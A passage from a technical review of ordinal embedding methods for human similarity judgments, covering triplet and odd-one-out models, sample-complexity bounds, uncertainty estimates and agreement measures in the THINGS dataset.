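The number of answers limits how accurate a map can be. For n items in d dimensions, Jain and colleagues show that a number of triplet comparisons proportional to nd log n is enough to predict new answers well. For 100 items in three dimensions, nd log n is between about 1,400 and 2,000, depending on the base of the logarithm. Van der Maaten and Weinberger also used a survey with 9,107 usable answers about 400 music artists. That is more than nd log n for two dimensions but less than for five. The formula leaves out a constant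 factor, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A researcher with too few answers may not notice, because the training error (the share of the fitted answers that the map gets wrong) can still be very low. A map of n items in d dimensions has nd adjustable coordinates, so when there are few answers, some arrangement of the items nearly always agrees with them.

A theorem in Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, shows that a map can fit every answer even when the answers are random. The theorem applies to a set of comparisons whose size is proportional to nD and whose answers are decided by coin tosses. For large n, and D of at least 240 but much smaller than the square root of n, the chance that some map in D dimensions agrees with every answer is at least about one half. That map would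 have zero training error but would predict new coin tosses no better than guessing.

### Fitting odd-one-out judgments

Researchers can split each odd-one-out judgment into two triplet comparisons and use any of the methods above. They can also model the choice among the three items directly. Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), from Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, does this for the THINGS objects. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, for how strongly the object has each of a set of properties. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, meaning that the model multiplies the two values for each property and adds up the results:

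$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f} x_{if}\,x_{jf}.$$

The probability that a person keeps i and j together and removes k is

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

This formula is a softmax over the three possible pairs. Suppose there are two properties, "animal" and "found at home", and the dog has values (2, 1), the wolf (2, 0), the lizard (1.5, 0) and the toaster (0, 1.5). If people are shown the dog, wolf and toaster, the similarities are 4 for dog and wolf, 1.5 for dog and toaster, and 0 for wolf and toaster. The model predicts that 91% of people will remove the toaster, and that 7% will remove the wolf because the dog and toaster are both found at home.

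The third item affects the model's prediction, as it affects people's choices. The similarity of dog and lizard is always 3, but the model predicts that 79% of people will keep them together when the third item is the toaster, and only 21% when it is the wolf.

To fit the values, SPoSE minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{answers}} \log P(\text{pair kept}) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{f} x_{if}.$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each value. It pushes small values to zero, so each object ends up with only a few properties. It also merges duplicate properties. If two objects both have a value of 1 on each of two identical properties, those properties add 2 to the objects' similarity and 2λ to each object's penalty. A single property with a value of 1.41 also adds 2 to the similarity, but adds only 1.41λ to each object's penalty. A penalty on squared values would be the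 same in both cases.

Values in a SPoSE map can't be negative and most are zero, so the map can't be rotated freely and people can often name its dimensions. That makes it more useful than an ordinary map for explaining why two things seem alike. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. When they refitted the model from other random starting points, on average about 39 dimensions matched closely between any two runs, so a dimension found in one run may be there only because of where the fitting started.

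Variational interpretable concept embeddings (VICE; Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), the successor to SPoSE, fits a mean and a standard deviation for each object's value on each dimension, instead of a single number. It also replaces the L1 penalty with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which assumes that most values are close to zero and the rest are spread widely. An object counts towards a dimension if the estimated probability that its value is above zero is at least 95%, with a correction for testing many objects at once. VICE drops any dimension with five or fewer such objects, whereas SPoSE relies on a cut-off that the researcher picks.

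SPoSE and VICE were equally accurate when using all of the roughly 1.5 million THINGS answers, at about 64% compared with 33% for guessing. With 5% of the training data, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. For a set of 36 foods, VICE needed five dimensions on average and SPoSE needed 16, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. VICE is therefore the better default for odd-one-out data, especially for a small collection.

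Both types of method are still in use. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* fitted people's answers with SPoSE and language models' answers with the crowd kernel. It used the number of dimensions from the human data for both.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

More dimensions always make it easier to fit the answers, so we can't use training error to choose the number of dimensions, d. The standard solution is to set some answers aside, fit maps with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and see which map best predicts the held-out answers.

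Agarwal and colleagues did this with pictures of a toy rabbit rendered in 55 materials, from metal to fabric. Seventy-five people each made 200 of the more than 78,000 possible triplet comparisons. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty that favours few dimensions, fitted each map to nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth. The best map mispredicted 21.3% of the unseen answers. Reducing it to two dimensions, which corresponded roughly to brightness and glossiness, raised the error rate by only half a percentage point. Distances calculated from physical measurements of the materials mispredicted 37.5%.

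A map can score well without predicting anything new if researchers test it on questions they also used to build it. If they test it on answers from the same people, the result shows only how well the map predicts those people. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) set aside one whole participant at a time for testing. On this stricter test, t-STE and soft ordinal embedding both made significantly fewer errors than a method that places the items along a single line.

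When several values of d predict about equally well, the smallest is usually best because it needs fewer answers. But d can also be too small. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that, for their coin-toss answers, a map in D dimensions can satisfy every comparison, but any map with less than a certain constant fraction of D dimensions satisfies barely more than half. Real concepts have more structure than coin tosses, so accuracy is likely to fall more gradually as d shrinks. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite experiments on six text encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers. Removing half of the numbers at random reduced performance by less than 10%, and performance dropped sharply only after about 90% were removed.

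### How certain the map is

A fitted map shows every item as a single point, even if only three answers determined where it went. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, give two ways to estimate how far each point might have moved with different answers. The simpler is a bootstrap, in which the researcher fits about 20 maps, each to a random 40% of the answers. The maps differ in size and angle, so the software rotates and rescales them to match as closely as possible. The mean and standard deviation of each distance across the maps then show how stable it is.

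For items i, j and k, with mean distances $\bar\rho$ and standard deviations $\bar\sigma$, the estimated probability that i really is nearer to j than to k is

$$\pi_{ijk} = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar\rho_{ik} - \bar\rho_{ij}}{\bar\sigma_{ik} + \bar\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the dog is 1.0 ± 0.2 from the wolf and 1.4 ± 0.3 from the lizard, the fraction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.79. A researcher who needs to be 95% sure should not report that the dog is nearer to the wolf on this evidence.

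The second way is Bayesian. It combines a broad prior for the positions with the STE model, then samples several hundred maps that are plausible given the answers. In simulations with 50 points, both estimates of uncertainty rose as the answers became noisier and fell as more answers were added. The bootstrap gave the more conservative estimates.

These uncertainty estimates also help to choose the number of dimensions, d. Lohaus and colleagues simulated noisy comparisons of 50 points from a three-dimensional dataset. STE's penalty kept falling as they added dimensions, but the average bootstrap uncertainty was lowest at three.

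Neither method can detect an error that every map shares, such as a wrong link function. The bootstrap as described also resamples individual answers, even though answers from the same person tend to be similar. When a few people each answer many questions, resampling participants, keeping each person's answers together, would better show how the map might change with new people.

### Is similarity a distance?

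The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, and the direct distance from A to C is never more than the distance through B, which is the triangle inequality. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people's similarity judgments break both rules. Nearly everyone he asked preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. His example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is like Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was like Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia had almost nothing in common.

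The Jamaica example is less of a problem for comparisons than for ratings. Suppose the dissimilarities are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 5 for Jamaica and Russia. No map can have these distances, since 1 + 1 is less than 5. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which fit on a line and keep the dissimilarities in the same order. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a constant exists for any complete, symmetric table of dissimilarities. However, the resulting map tends to need many dimensions and to put all the items at nearly the same distance from each other. On a map with few dimensions, Cuba has to be near both Jamaica and Russia, so those two end up closer together than people would put them.

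Triplet comparisons can also contradict one another, so that no map can fit them all. If people judge A to be more like B than like C, B more like C than like A, and C more like A than like B, then the distance AB must be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB.

Asymmetry is easy to miss because a map has only one distance for each pair and the fit averages the two directions. Odd-one-out judgments can't show it, since none of the three items is the reference. Researchers can check triplet comparisons for it with Victor and colleagues' test. If the asymmetry arises because people pick a few prominent items whatever the reference, giving each item its own bias in the response model may be enough to correct for it.

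Tversky's own solution was to give up distances and count features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b depends on the features they share and the features that only one of them has:

$$s(a,b) = f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

Here A and B are the two sets of features, and f measures how much a set matters. The judgment is asymmetric if α and β differ. Suppose North Korea and China share four features, North Korea has two others, and China has six others. If every feature counts as 1, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, then North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −1.2. The model is difficult to apply in practice because somebody has to list the features first.

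SPoSE learns features from the answers and uses their dot products as similarities. These similarities are symmetric, but they are not distances. In the invented example, the lizard's similarity to the dog is 3 and its similarity to itself is only 2.25, whereas on a map no point can be closer to another point than to itself. When Zheng and colleagues used ordinary distances instead of dot products, the predictions were only slightly worse, so treating similarity as a distance seems to reduce accuracy very little for everyday objects.

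Some apparent failures come from people changing which features they compare. Cuba, for example, resembles Jamaica in location and Russia in politics. In a similar example from Zheng and colleagues, a person shown a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. SPoSE takes into account the other items on the screen, but it gives each pair a fixed similarity and colour a fixed weight. A fuller model would let the weights depend on the other items, but fitting it would take more data.

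The objection hardly matters when a map is used only to predict answers. Jain and colleagues show that their guarantees about predicting new answers hold whatever the true probabilities are, so this use doesn't require assuming that similarity is a distance. The fitted map is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best map of its kind, but even the best map may predict poorly if people's answers do not fit any map. Researchers can check for this by testing the fitted map on held-out answers.

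Interpreting the distances themselves requires a link function that is at least roughly right. One check is to ask many people the same questions and compare the share who give each answer with the model's probabilities. For VICE, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with 1,000 sets of three objects, each judged about 25 times. A model can pick the most popular answer and still fail this check by predicting 95% agreement where only 60% of people agree.

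## How many answers are needed to recover the distances

A fitted map can predict people's answers well and still have its distances wrong. Prediction means guessing answers that nobody has given yet, while recovery means getting close to the true embedding, assuming that one exists. Mathematicians have worked out how the number of answers needed for each grows with the number of items n and the number of dimensions d. Their formulas are a good guide to how much harder a bigger study is, but a poor guide to how many answers to buy. (Logarithms below are natural unless marked log₂.)

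### What comparisons can determine

Triplet comparisons can never determine a map's position, orientation or scale. With few items, they also leave the relative distances largely undetermined. If a dog is at 0 on a line and a wolf is at 1, the three possible comparisons have the same answers whether a toaster is at 2.1 or at 1,000.

Each further item narrows the range. Suppose we add a lizard at 3 and move the toaster to 5.5. If the other three items stay where they are, comparing distances from the lizard limits the toaster to a one-unit range. The toaster is further from the lizard than the wolf is, so it must be beyond 5, and it is nearer to the lizard than the dog is, so it can't be beyond 6.

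Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that this room shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015), Arias-Castro simplified and extended their proof. Suppose the items fill a bounded, connected region more and more densely. If every comparison of two pairs (is i closer to j than k is to l?) is available and correct, any map that agrees with all of them approaches the true one, apart from shift, rotation, reflection and scale. Arias-Castro showed that triplet comparisons are enough for this, but gave a convergence rate only for comparisons of two pairs. At that rate, the error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap, which is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest item. If the items are evenly spread, halving the gap takes about twice as many items on a line, eight times as many in three dimensions and a thousand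 times as many in ten.

Human concepts may not meet the condition that the region is connected. Suppose the animals form one tight group on a line and the household appliances form another, far away. Moving the appliances further away as a group changes no triplet comparison, so even a complete and error-free set of answers can't determine the gap between the groups.

These results also assume that no comparison is missing or wrong, but anyone who pays for answers will have both problems. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) notes that there is comparatively little theory for either problem when the data consist only of comparisons.

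### The fewest answers that could be enough

In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak asked how few answers could settle every triplet comparison among n items. Their counting argument is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so m answers can distinguish at most 2^m possibilities.

Suppose five items are already on a flat map and a sixth has to be placed. The answers must at least establish the order of the five by distance from the sixth. Five items have 120 possible orders, but most can't occur on a flat map. For each pair of items, a straight line halfway between them separates the places nearer to one from the places nearer to the other. Five items have ten such lines, which generally cut the map into 46 regions, and every place within a region gives the same order. Telling 46 orders apart takes at least six answers,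 because five can distinguish only 32.

For a large number k of items in d dimensions, the number of regions is about

$$\frac{k^{2d}}{2^d\,d!}.$$

The logarithm of the number of regions grows like 2d log₂ k, so placing each new item takes at least on the order of that many answers, and placing all the items takes on the order of dn log n. For 100 items in three dimensions, adding up the base-2 logarithms of the exact numbers of regions gives about 2,500 answers. No method can guarantee to settle all 485,100 triplet comparisons with fewer, however well it chooses the questions and however reliable the people are.

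Choosing questions at random requires far more of them. The new item's region has at least d sides, each corresponding to one particular question, and the order stays uncertain until a researcher has asked all of those questions. In three dimensions, a researcher who has asked a random half of the questions about the new item has at most a one-in-eight chance of having asked the three necessary ones. An even chance requires about 79% of the questions. Settling every comparison with random questions therefore takes on the order of n³ questions, which *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (Perrot and von Luxburg, 2018) describes as essentially all of them.

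Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that a method that chooses each question based on earlier answers needs only order dn log n answers, and their simulations with up to 30 items fit this. Arias-Castro shows that slightly more than order n well-chosen, error-free comparisons are enough if the map only has to approach the true one as n grows. Most comparisons that random questions leave unresolved are close calls, such as whether a spoon is more like a fork or a knife, and few uses of similarity data depend on getting all of them right.

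### Predicting new answers

Random questions become much more efficient if the researcher accepts mistakes on a fixed share of new questions, say 5%. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) shows that when d is smaller than n, the number of answers needed is proportional to nd.

Their proof treats each comparison as a polynomial. Item i is nearer to j than to k exactly when

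$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 - \|x_i - x_k\|^2 < 0,$$

and the left side has degree 2 in the coordinates of the map. The signs of m such polynomials in nd unknowns can form at most about (cm/nd)^(nd) patterns, for some constant c, whereas m yes-or-no answers have 2^m conceivable patterns. Once m exceeds a certain multiple of nd, most conceivable patterns fit no map at all. A map that fits that many answers is therefore unlikely to have done so by luck.

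Alon and colleagues also cover the case where similarity is not a distance. If dissimilarities only have to be symmetric, prediction takes on the order of n² answers. For 100 items, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 answers, compared with 300 for a three-dimensional map. Treating similarity as a distance saves a lot of data, but a researcher who doubts that assumption can still predict answers without asking all n³ questions.

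Fewer answers are also needed when the comparisons are easy. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) considers comparisons in which the further item is more than 1 + α times as far away as the nearer one. For α below 1, order n/α² answers are enough, whatever the number of dimensions. The proof projects the map onto a random line. Because of the margin, distances along the line still give the right answer to noticeably more than half of the comparisons, and positions on a line have too little freedom to match that many answers in a large random set.

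Leaving out constants again, n/α² is smaller than nd only if α is greater than 1/√d. In three dimensions, the further item would have to be at least 58% further away than the nearer one, which rules out many useful questions. In 66 dimensions, 12% is enough. The result is therefore most relevant to maps with many dimensions, but a researcher can't know beforehand which questions have a clear margin.

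Both bounds cover only the number of answers, not the computation needed to find a map that fits them. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that this computation can be very hard. If a standard conjecture in computer science holds, it is intractable in the worst case to tell a set of comparisons that some map satisfies almost completely from a set on which no map does much better than guessing. Real data seem to be easier to fit, since Vankadara and colleagues found that popular methods usually reach a training error close to zero.

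Jain and colleagues derived a bound for answers that contain mistakes. Their measure is the excess risk, which is the fitted map's average penalty on new answers minus the true map's. For a d-dimensional map and m randomly chosen questions, their Theorem 1 leads to

$$R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; 8L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,dn\log n}{m}} + L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{288\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here γ is the largest squared distance any item may have from the centre of the map, L is the fastest rate at which the penalty can change (1 for the logistic model), and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term measures how well the most flexible map allowed could fit pure noise. Doubling the number of items takes slightly more than twice as many answers for the same guarantee. Halving the excess risk takes four times as many because of the square root.

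*Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) later showed that the d in this bound is partly an artefact of the proof. The proof depends on the sum of the items' squared distances from the centre. That sum is at most nγ in any number of dimensions, but the earlier paper used the looser limit √d·nγ. With the tighter limit, the number of answers needed grows like n log n. The number of dimensions still matters if extra dimensions spread the items out, because γ then rises.

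### From predictions to distances

Unlike prediction, recovery requires a known link function to convert the share of people who give each answer into a distance. If 73% of people say that a dog is more like a wolf than a lizard, the logistic link implies that the squared distance from dog to lizard is 1 greater than the squared distance from dog to wolf. If 99.9% say that a dog is more like a wolf than a toaster, the difference is 6.9.

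With the cumulative normal distribution as the link, the same shares would give differences of 0.61 and 3.1. The change of scale is harmless, but the second difference is now five times the first instead of seven times. A researcher who assumes the wrong link gets distorted distances, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the distortion.

Near-unanimous answers also make distances hard to recover. Once nearly everyone picks the wolf over the toaster, moving the toaster further away hardly changes the answers. In the recovery bound, this appears as division by the square of the link's smallest slope. The logistic link has a slope of 0.25 where people are evenly split, but Jain and colleagues can guarantee only 0.0006 for γ = 1. Dividing by the square of that number makes the bound more than two million times larger. Real maps should do much better than this worst case, but some disagreement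 between people still helps recovery, because it shows how much further away one item is than another.

Even exact knowledge of these differences leaves one number undetermined, the average distance. Jain and colleagues describe the comparisons as "blind" to it. Suppose three items lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, so their squared distances are 1, 4 and 9. Adding 5 to each gives 6, 9 and 14, which leaves the differences, and therefore the predicted answers, unchanged. The extreme case is the regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle. All the differences are then zero, whatever the triangle's size.

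We can recover the missing number by limiting the number of dimensions. In the example, the new distances are 2.45, 3 and 3.74. Because 2.45 + 3 is more than 3.74, the items now form a triangle instead of a line. If we know that the items belong on a line, we can rule out the added 5.

Jain and colleagues prove that this works in general when there are more than d + 2 items. Write D for the table of squared distances, C for the same table after subtracting the average squared distance from every entry off the diagonal, and J for a table with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Then

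$$D = C + \lambda_2(C)\,J,$$

where λ₂(C) is the second-largest eigenvalue of C. The differences determine C, and C determines the constant. This depends on the map having few dimensions. If a researcher allows n − 1 dimensions, any large enough constant gives a valid map, so the answers no longer determine the ratio of long distances to short ones.

The 2016 paper proved that the fitted map converges to the true one, but gave no rate for the whole map. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* supplied one. When n is well above 2d, the average squared error in the table of dot products between items, which determines the map up to rotation and reflection, is at most of order

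$$\frac{L}{C_f^2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,n\log n}{m}},$$

where C_f is the smallest slope of the link. Recovery therefore has the same dependence on n and m as prediction, multiplied by the penalty for a flat link. The square root is easy to lose. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* quotes the 2016 recovery bound without it, which would mean that twice as many answers halve the squared error. The proved bound requires four times as many.

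The 2017 paper also considers items with p known features, such as measurements that software has extracted from a picture. The task is then to learn how much each feature, or combination of features, matters to people. If the features are evenly spread, the number of answers needed grows roughly like dp, and only logarithmically with the number of items. With 100 features, a collection of 50,000 pictures would need hardly more answers than one of 1,000. This works only if the features include whatever people respond to. The paper's lower bound, which matches its upper bound apart from logarithmic factors, shows that no fitting method can do much better in the worst case, even if only a few of the features matter.

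Ghosh, Chen and Yue (2019), in *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, use a different method, which starts by choosing d + 3 items as landmarks and collecting comparisons with each landmark as the reference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons estimates every item's squared distance from each landmark, apart from one unknown constant per landmark. The eigenvalue result above helps to determine these constants. The method then places the landmarks and calculates every other item's position from its distances to them.

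Ghosh and colleagues prove that on the order of d⁸n log n answers are enough to keep the average error in position below a constant. In three dimensions, d⁸ is 6,561, compared with a factor of 3 in the other bounds, though they expect that a better proof would reduce it. Their method takes less computing time but needs more answers. In simulations it handled a million items using 200 n log n simulated answers, or about 2.8 billion. That makes it useful when answers are free, as with clicks on a website, but a poor choice when each answer costs money.

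### Why the formulas are not budgets

For 100 items in three dimensions, dn log n gives a manageable total of about 1,380 answers, but it leaves out the bound's constants. Suppose L and γ are 1 and the excess risk must be at most 0.1, compared with an average penalty of 0.69 for pure guessing. The first term of the bound then requires about 159 million answers. Only 485,100 distinct triplet comparisons exist, so researchers would have to ask each one about 330 times. With that much data, they could predict the answers directly, without a map.

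The tighter limit from the 2017 paper reduces the requirement to about 53 million answers, still about 109 times the number of questions. The bound is a guarantee that covers even the least favourable map and set of answers. It reliably shows how the requirement grows but gives almost no indication of its actual size.

The numbers are much smaller in practice. Sievert, Nowak and Rogers (2023), in *Efficiently Learning Relative Similarity Embeddings with Crowdsourcing*, report that an accurate two-dimensional map of 50 chemistry molecules typically takes about 10,000 answers, or about 26 times dn log n. Assuming the same multiple applies to 100 molecules in three dimensions, they estimate about 35,000 answers. The table extends the calculation to the 1,854 THINGS objects in 66 dimensions, the number of dimensions in the map that Hebart and colleagues fitted.

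| Items | Dimensions | Distinct triplet comparisons | dn log n | Answers at the molecules' multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 58,800 | 391 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 485,100 | 1,380 | 35,000 |
| 1,854 | 66 | 3.2 billion | 0.92 million | 24 million |

Other studies use far smaller multiples. Vankadara and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with 15 datasets and found that 2dn log n randomly chosen comparisons gave good reconstructions. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends starting with one or two times dn log n. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) planned 2,000 comparisons for 100 items because prediction accuracy levelled off at about 3n log₂ n in its simulations. The advice for 100 items in three dimensions therefore ranges from about 1,400 to 35,000 answers.

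Much of this range could come from how consistently people answer. The counting argument credits each answer with a full bit. If people choose the nearer item with probability p, an answer carries only

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 0.53 when p is 90%, 0.16 when it is 73% and 0.03 when it is 60%. The minimum number of answers therefore rises by a factor of about two, six or 34. The molecules' multiple of 26 would not be surprising if people were often close to guessing, whereas software that generates comparisons from known positions can be right every time.

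The number of answers needed also depends on the target accuracy. Because of the square root, a study that wants a fifth of the excess risk may need 25 times as many answers, so "accurate" and "good" results can require very different numbers of answers. The number of dimensions, d, is partly the researcher's choice. If people compared the molecules on five dimensions but the map showed only two, 10,000 answers would be ten times dn log n with d = 5, instead of 26 times with d = 2.

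The THINGS data suggest that 24 million answers is more than that collection requires. The roughly 1.5 million odd-one-out judgments used to compare SPoSE and VICE are equivalent to about three million triplet comparisons, which is 4.4 times dn log n when d is SPoSE's 49 dimensions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* reports that the released THINGS embeddings, which were fitted to a large set of such judgments, come close to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people disagree.

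A pilot study is a better basis for deciding how many answers to collect than a multiple taken from another study. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* advises researchers to collect a first batch, fit a map, and add answers while the error still falls significantly. That works for prediction. To plan for recovering the distances, a researcher can treat the pilot map as the truth, simulate answers with about as much disagreement as people showed, and fit new maps to different numbers of simulated answers. Because the true distances are known in the simulation, the researcher can see how many answers it takes to get close to them.

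### Assumptions that people's answers break

The simulation can still be too optimistic, because it usually relies on the same assumptions as the theorems. Jain and colleagues assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. But a participant who compares everything by colour gives many answers that are wrong in the same direction. Another hundred answers from that person won't cancel the error, but a hundred from other people might. For a group map, 10,000 answers from 500 people are therefore more useful than 10,000 from 20 people.

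The theorems also assume that the researcher draws questions uniformly at random from all triplets. A screen on which people rank eight items produces 28 linked comparisons, and adaptive sampling favours some questions over others. Either method may be a sensible way to save money, but the bounds above don't directly apply to the data it produces.

The link function is known in a simulation but not for people. It may also differ between questions, since people can be just as unsure when they don't recognise an item as when two items are equally similar. The model treats both kinds of uncertainty as information about distance.

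Recovery also assumes that everyone shares one embedding. Suppose half of the participants judge by appearance and always say a wolf is more like a grey rug than like a goldfish, while the other half judge by meaning and always choose the goldfish. The pooled answers split evenly, so the fitted map puts the rug and the goldfish at the same distance from the wolf. More answers would make that estimate more precise, but it would still describe neither group.

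## How far people agree, and what the agreement measures

A map of a group's answers can be precise without describing anyone in the group, as in the example of the wolf, the rug and the goldfish. To check for this, a researcher has to ask the same questions more than once. Asking different people shows how far they agree, and asking the same person again shows how much of the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

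### Split halves and noise ceilings

The usual measure of agreement for ratings and distances is the split-half correlation, which compares the average answers from two halves of the participants. It was 0.91 for the visual search task in *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*.

That figure understates the reliability of the full dataset, because each half had only eight of the 16 people. Suppose the true differences between pairs of items have variance T, and the averages from each half contain independent errors with variance E. The correlation between halves is then r = T/(T + E). Averaging over everyone cuts the error variance to E/2, so the reliability of the full dataset is

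$$\frac{T}{T + E/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which raises 0.91 to 0.95. For a group k times as large as the one measured, the formula becomes kr/(1 + (k−1)r).

Split-half correlation can be high even when individuals disagree. Two random halves of the wolf study would contain similar numbers of rug people and goldfish people, so their averages would match closely even though the two groups disagree. The formula with k below 1 gives the agreement between individuals. The 24 raters in the first study by Verheyen and colleagues had a reliability of 0.96, which implies a correlation of about 0.50 between any two of them. For the arrangements, a reliability of 0.88 implies a correlation of about 0.23.

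Odd-one-out judgments are choices, so researchers usually measure agreement as the share of people who give the most common answer. If 60% of people remove the table from "knife, table, candelabra", a model can do no better than predict "table" every time and be right 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of this share over many questions.

Ceilings calculated this way are slightly too high, because the researcher picks the most common answer after seeing the sample. If everybody guessed among the three items, no model could be right more than a third of the time in the long run. Yet the most common answer would average 56% of the responses with five answers per question, and about 41% with 40. The bias nearly disappears for questions with a clear favourite. A researcher can also predict each person's answer from the majority of the other people's answers, but this estimate tends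 to be too low.

Some papers instead report how often two people agree, which is lower than the share who choose the most common answer. If 90% of people remove the toaster and 10% remove the wolf, two random people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), although a model could be right 90% of the time by always removing the toaster. Agreement figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

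### The THINGS collection

The odd-one-out judgments for THINGS came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Workers saw unlabeled photographs of three of the 1,854 objects and clicked the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues told them to focus on the object but gave no criterion for choosing. Each task had 20 questions, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked.

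14,025 workers gave 5,517,400 answers. Hebart and colleagues dropped workers who had answered very fast in at least five tasks, clicked too repetitively, or given more than three different ages. A task counted as very fast if more than a quarter of its answers took under 0.8 seconds and more than half took under 1.1 seconds, when the median was 2.8 seconds. These rules removed 14.83% of the answers and left 4.70 million from 12,340 people, an average of about 380 each. Exclusions had removed only 8.65% of the early batch of 1.45 million answers that Zheng and colleagues used. To allow for exclusions, the researchers had collected 10% more answers than they needed, which turned out to be too few.

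Each answer involves three pairs of objects, so the 4.57 million answers used for the map sampled each of the 1.7 million pairs about eight times. A complete collection would show each pair 1,852 times, once with every possible third object.

Hebart and colleagues used the other 125,101 answers to measure agreement. They gave three sets of 1,000 questions to many people, and one of those sets to the same people twice.

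| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Accuracy of the fitted map on new answers | 64.13% |
| Noise ceiling between people (three sets of questions) | 67.67%, 68.74% and 68.91% |
| Noise ceiling within a person | 86.34% |

Hebart and colleagues fitted the map with SPoSE, which uses the same property values for an object regardless of who is judging it, so the fair comparison for its accuracy is the ceiling set by agreement between people. On the two newer sets of questions, a perfect model of this kind could have beaten guessing by 34 or 35 percentage points, and SPoSE beat it by 31. That is 87% to 90% of the possible improvement, and the true share is probably a little higher because the ceilings are slightly too high.

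Tripling the number of answers did not improve overall accuracy, which had been 64.60% with the early batch, but it revealed 66 dimensions instead of 49. Before collecting the extra data, Hebart and colleagues had predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million answers, by fitting maps to growing portions of the early batch and extrapolating. Some of the new dimensions split older ones, such as one that had mixed "green" and "plant-related", and others were narrower, such as "dessert" instead of "food".

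The larger dataset also improved predictions of similarity within categories. Hebart and colleagues compared the maps with eight existing sets of ratings for categories such as animals, furniture and vehicles. The new map did better on seven of them, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.04 higher on average.

This improvement can barely raise accuracy on random questions, because so few of them compare objects within a single category. If a category contains 5% of the objects, only about one random set of three in 8,000 falls entirely within it. Among 4.7 million answers, about 590 would compare objects within that category, whose 93 objects form almost 130,000 possible sets of three. A researcher interested in differences between animals would learn much more by asking about sets of animals than by buying more random questions. Hebart and colleagues doubted that more data of the same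 kind would justify its cost, and suggested studying individual differences or similarity within categories instead.

### Why people agree with themselves more than with others

A model that treats everyone alike can't exceed about 68% accuracy on the THINGS questions. If individuals repeat their own answers much more often than that, a model of each person could do better. Hebart and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining predictable variation lies in differences between people.

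However, 86.34% is an upper bound. The repeated question came only 16 to 20 questions after the original, or about a minute later at the median pace, so some people would have remembered their answer.

The scoring may inflate the figure too. Hebart and colleagues define consistency as the share of answers that match the most common one. If they scored a person's two answers this way, a match would count as 100% and a mismatch as 50%, so 86.34% would mean that people repeated their answer only 73% of the time. The published description doesn't make clear whether they did this or simply counted matches. A ceiling of 68% between people implies that two random people agree on roughly 51% to 68% of the questions. Either way, people are more consistent with themselves than with each other, but the gap could be much smaller than 18 points.

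Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, argue that people attach different concepts to the same words. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each a single target, either one of ten animals or one of ten US politicians. Someone given "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The two answers matched 88% of the time.

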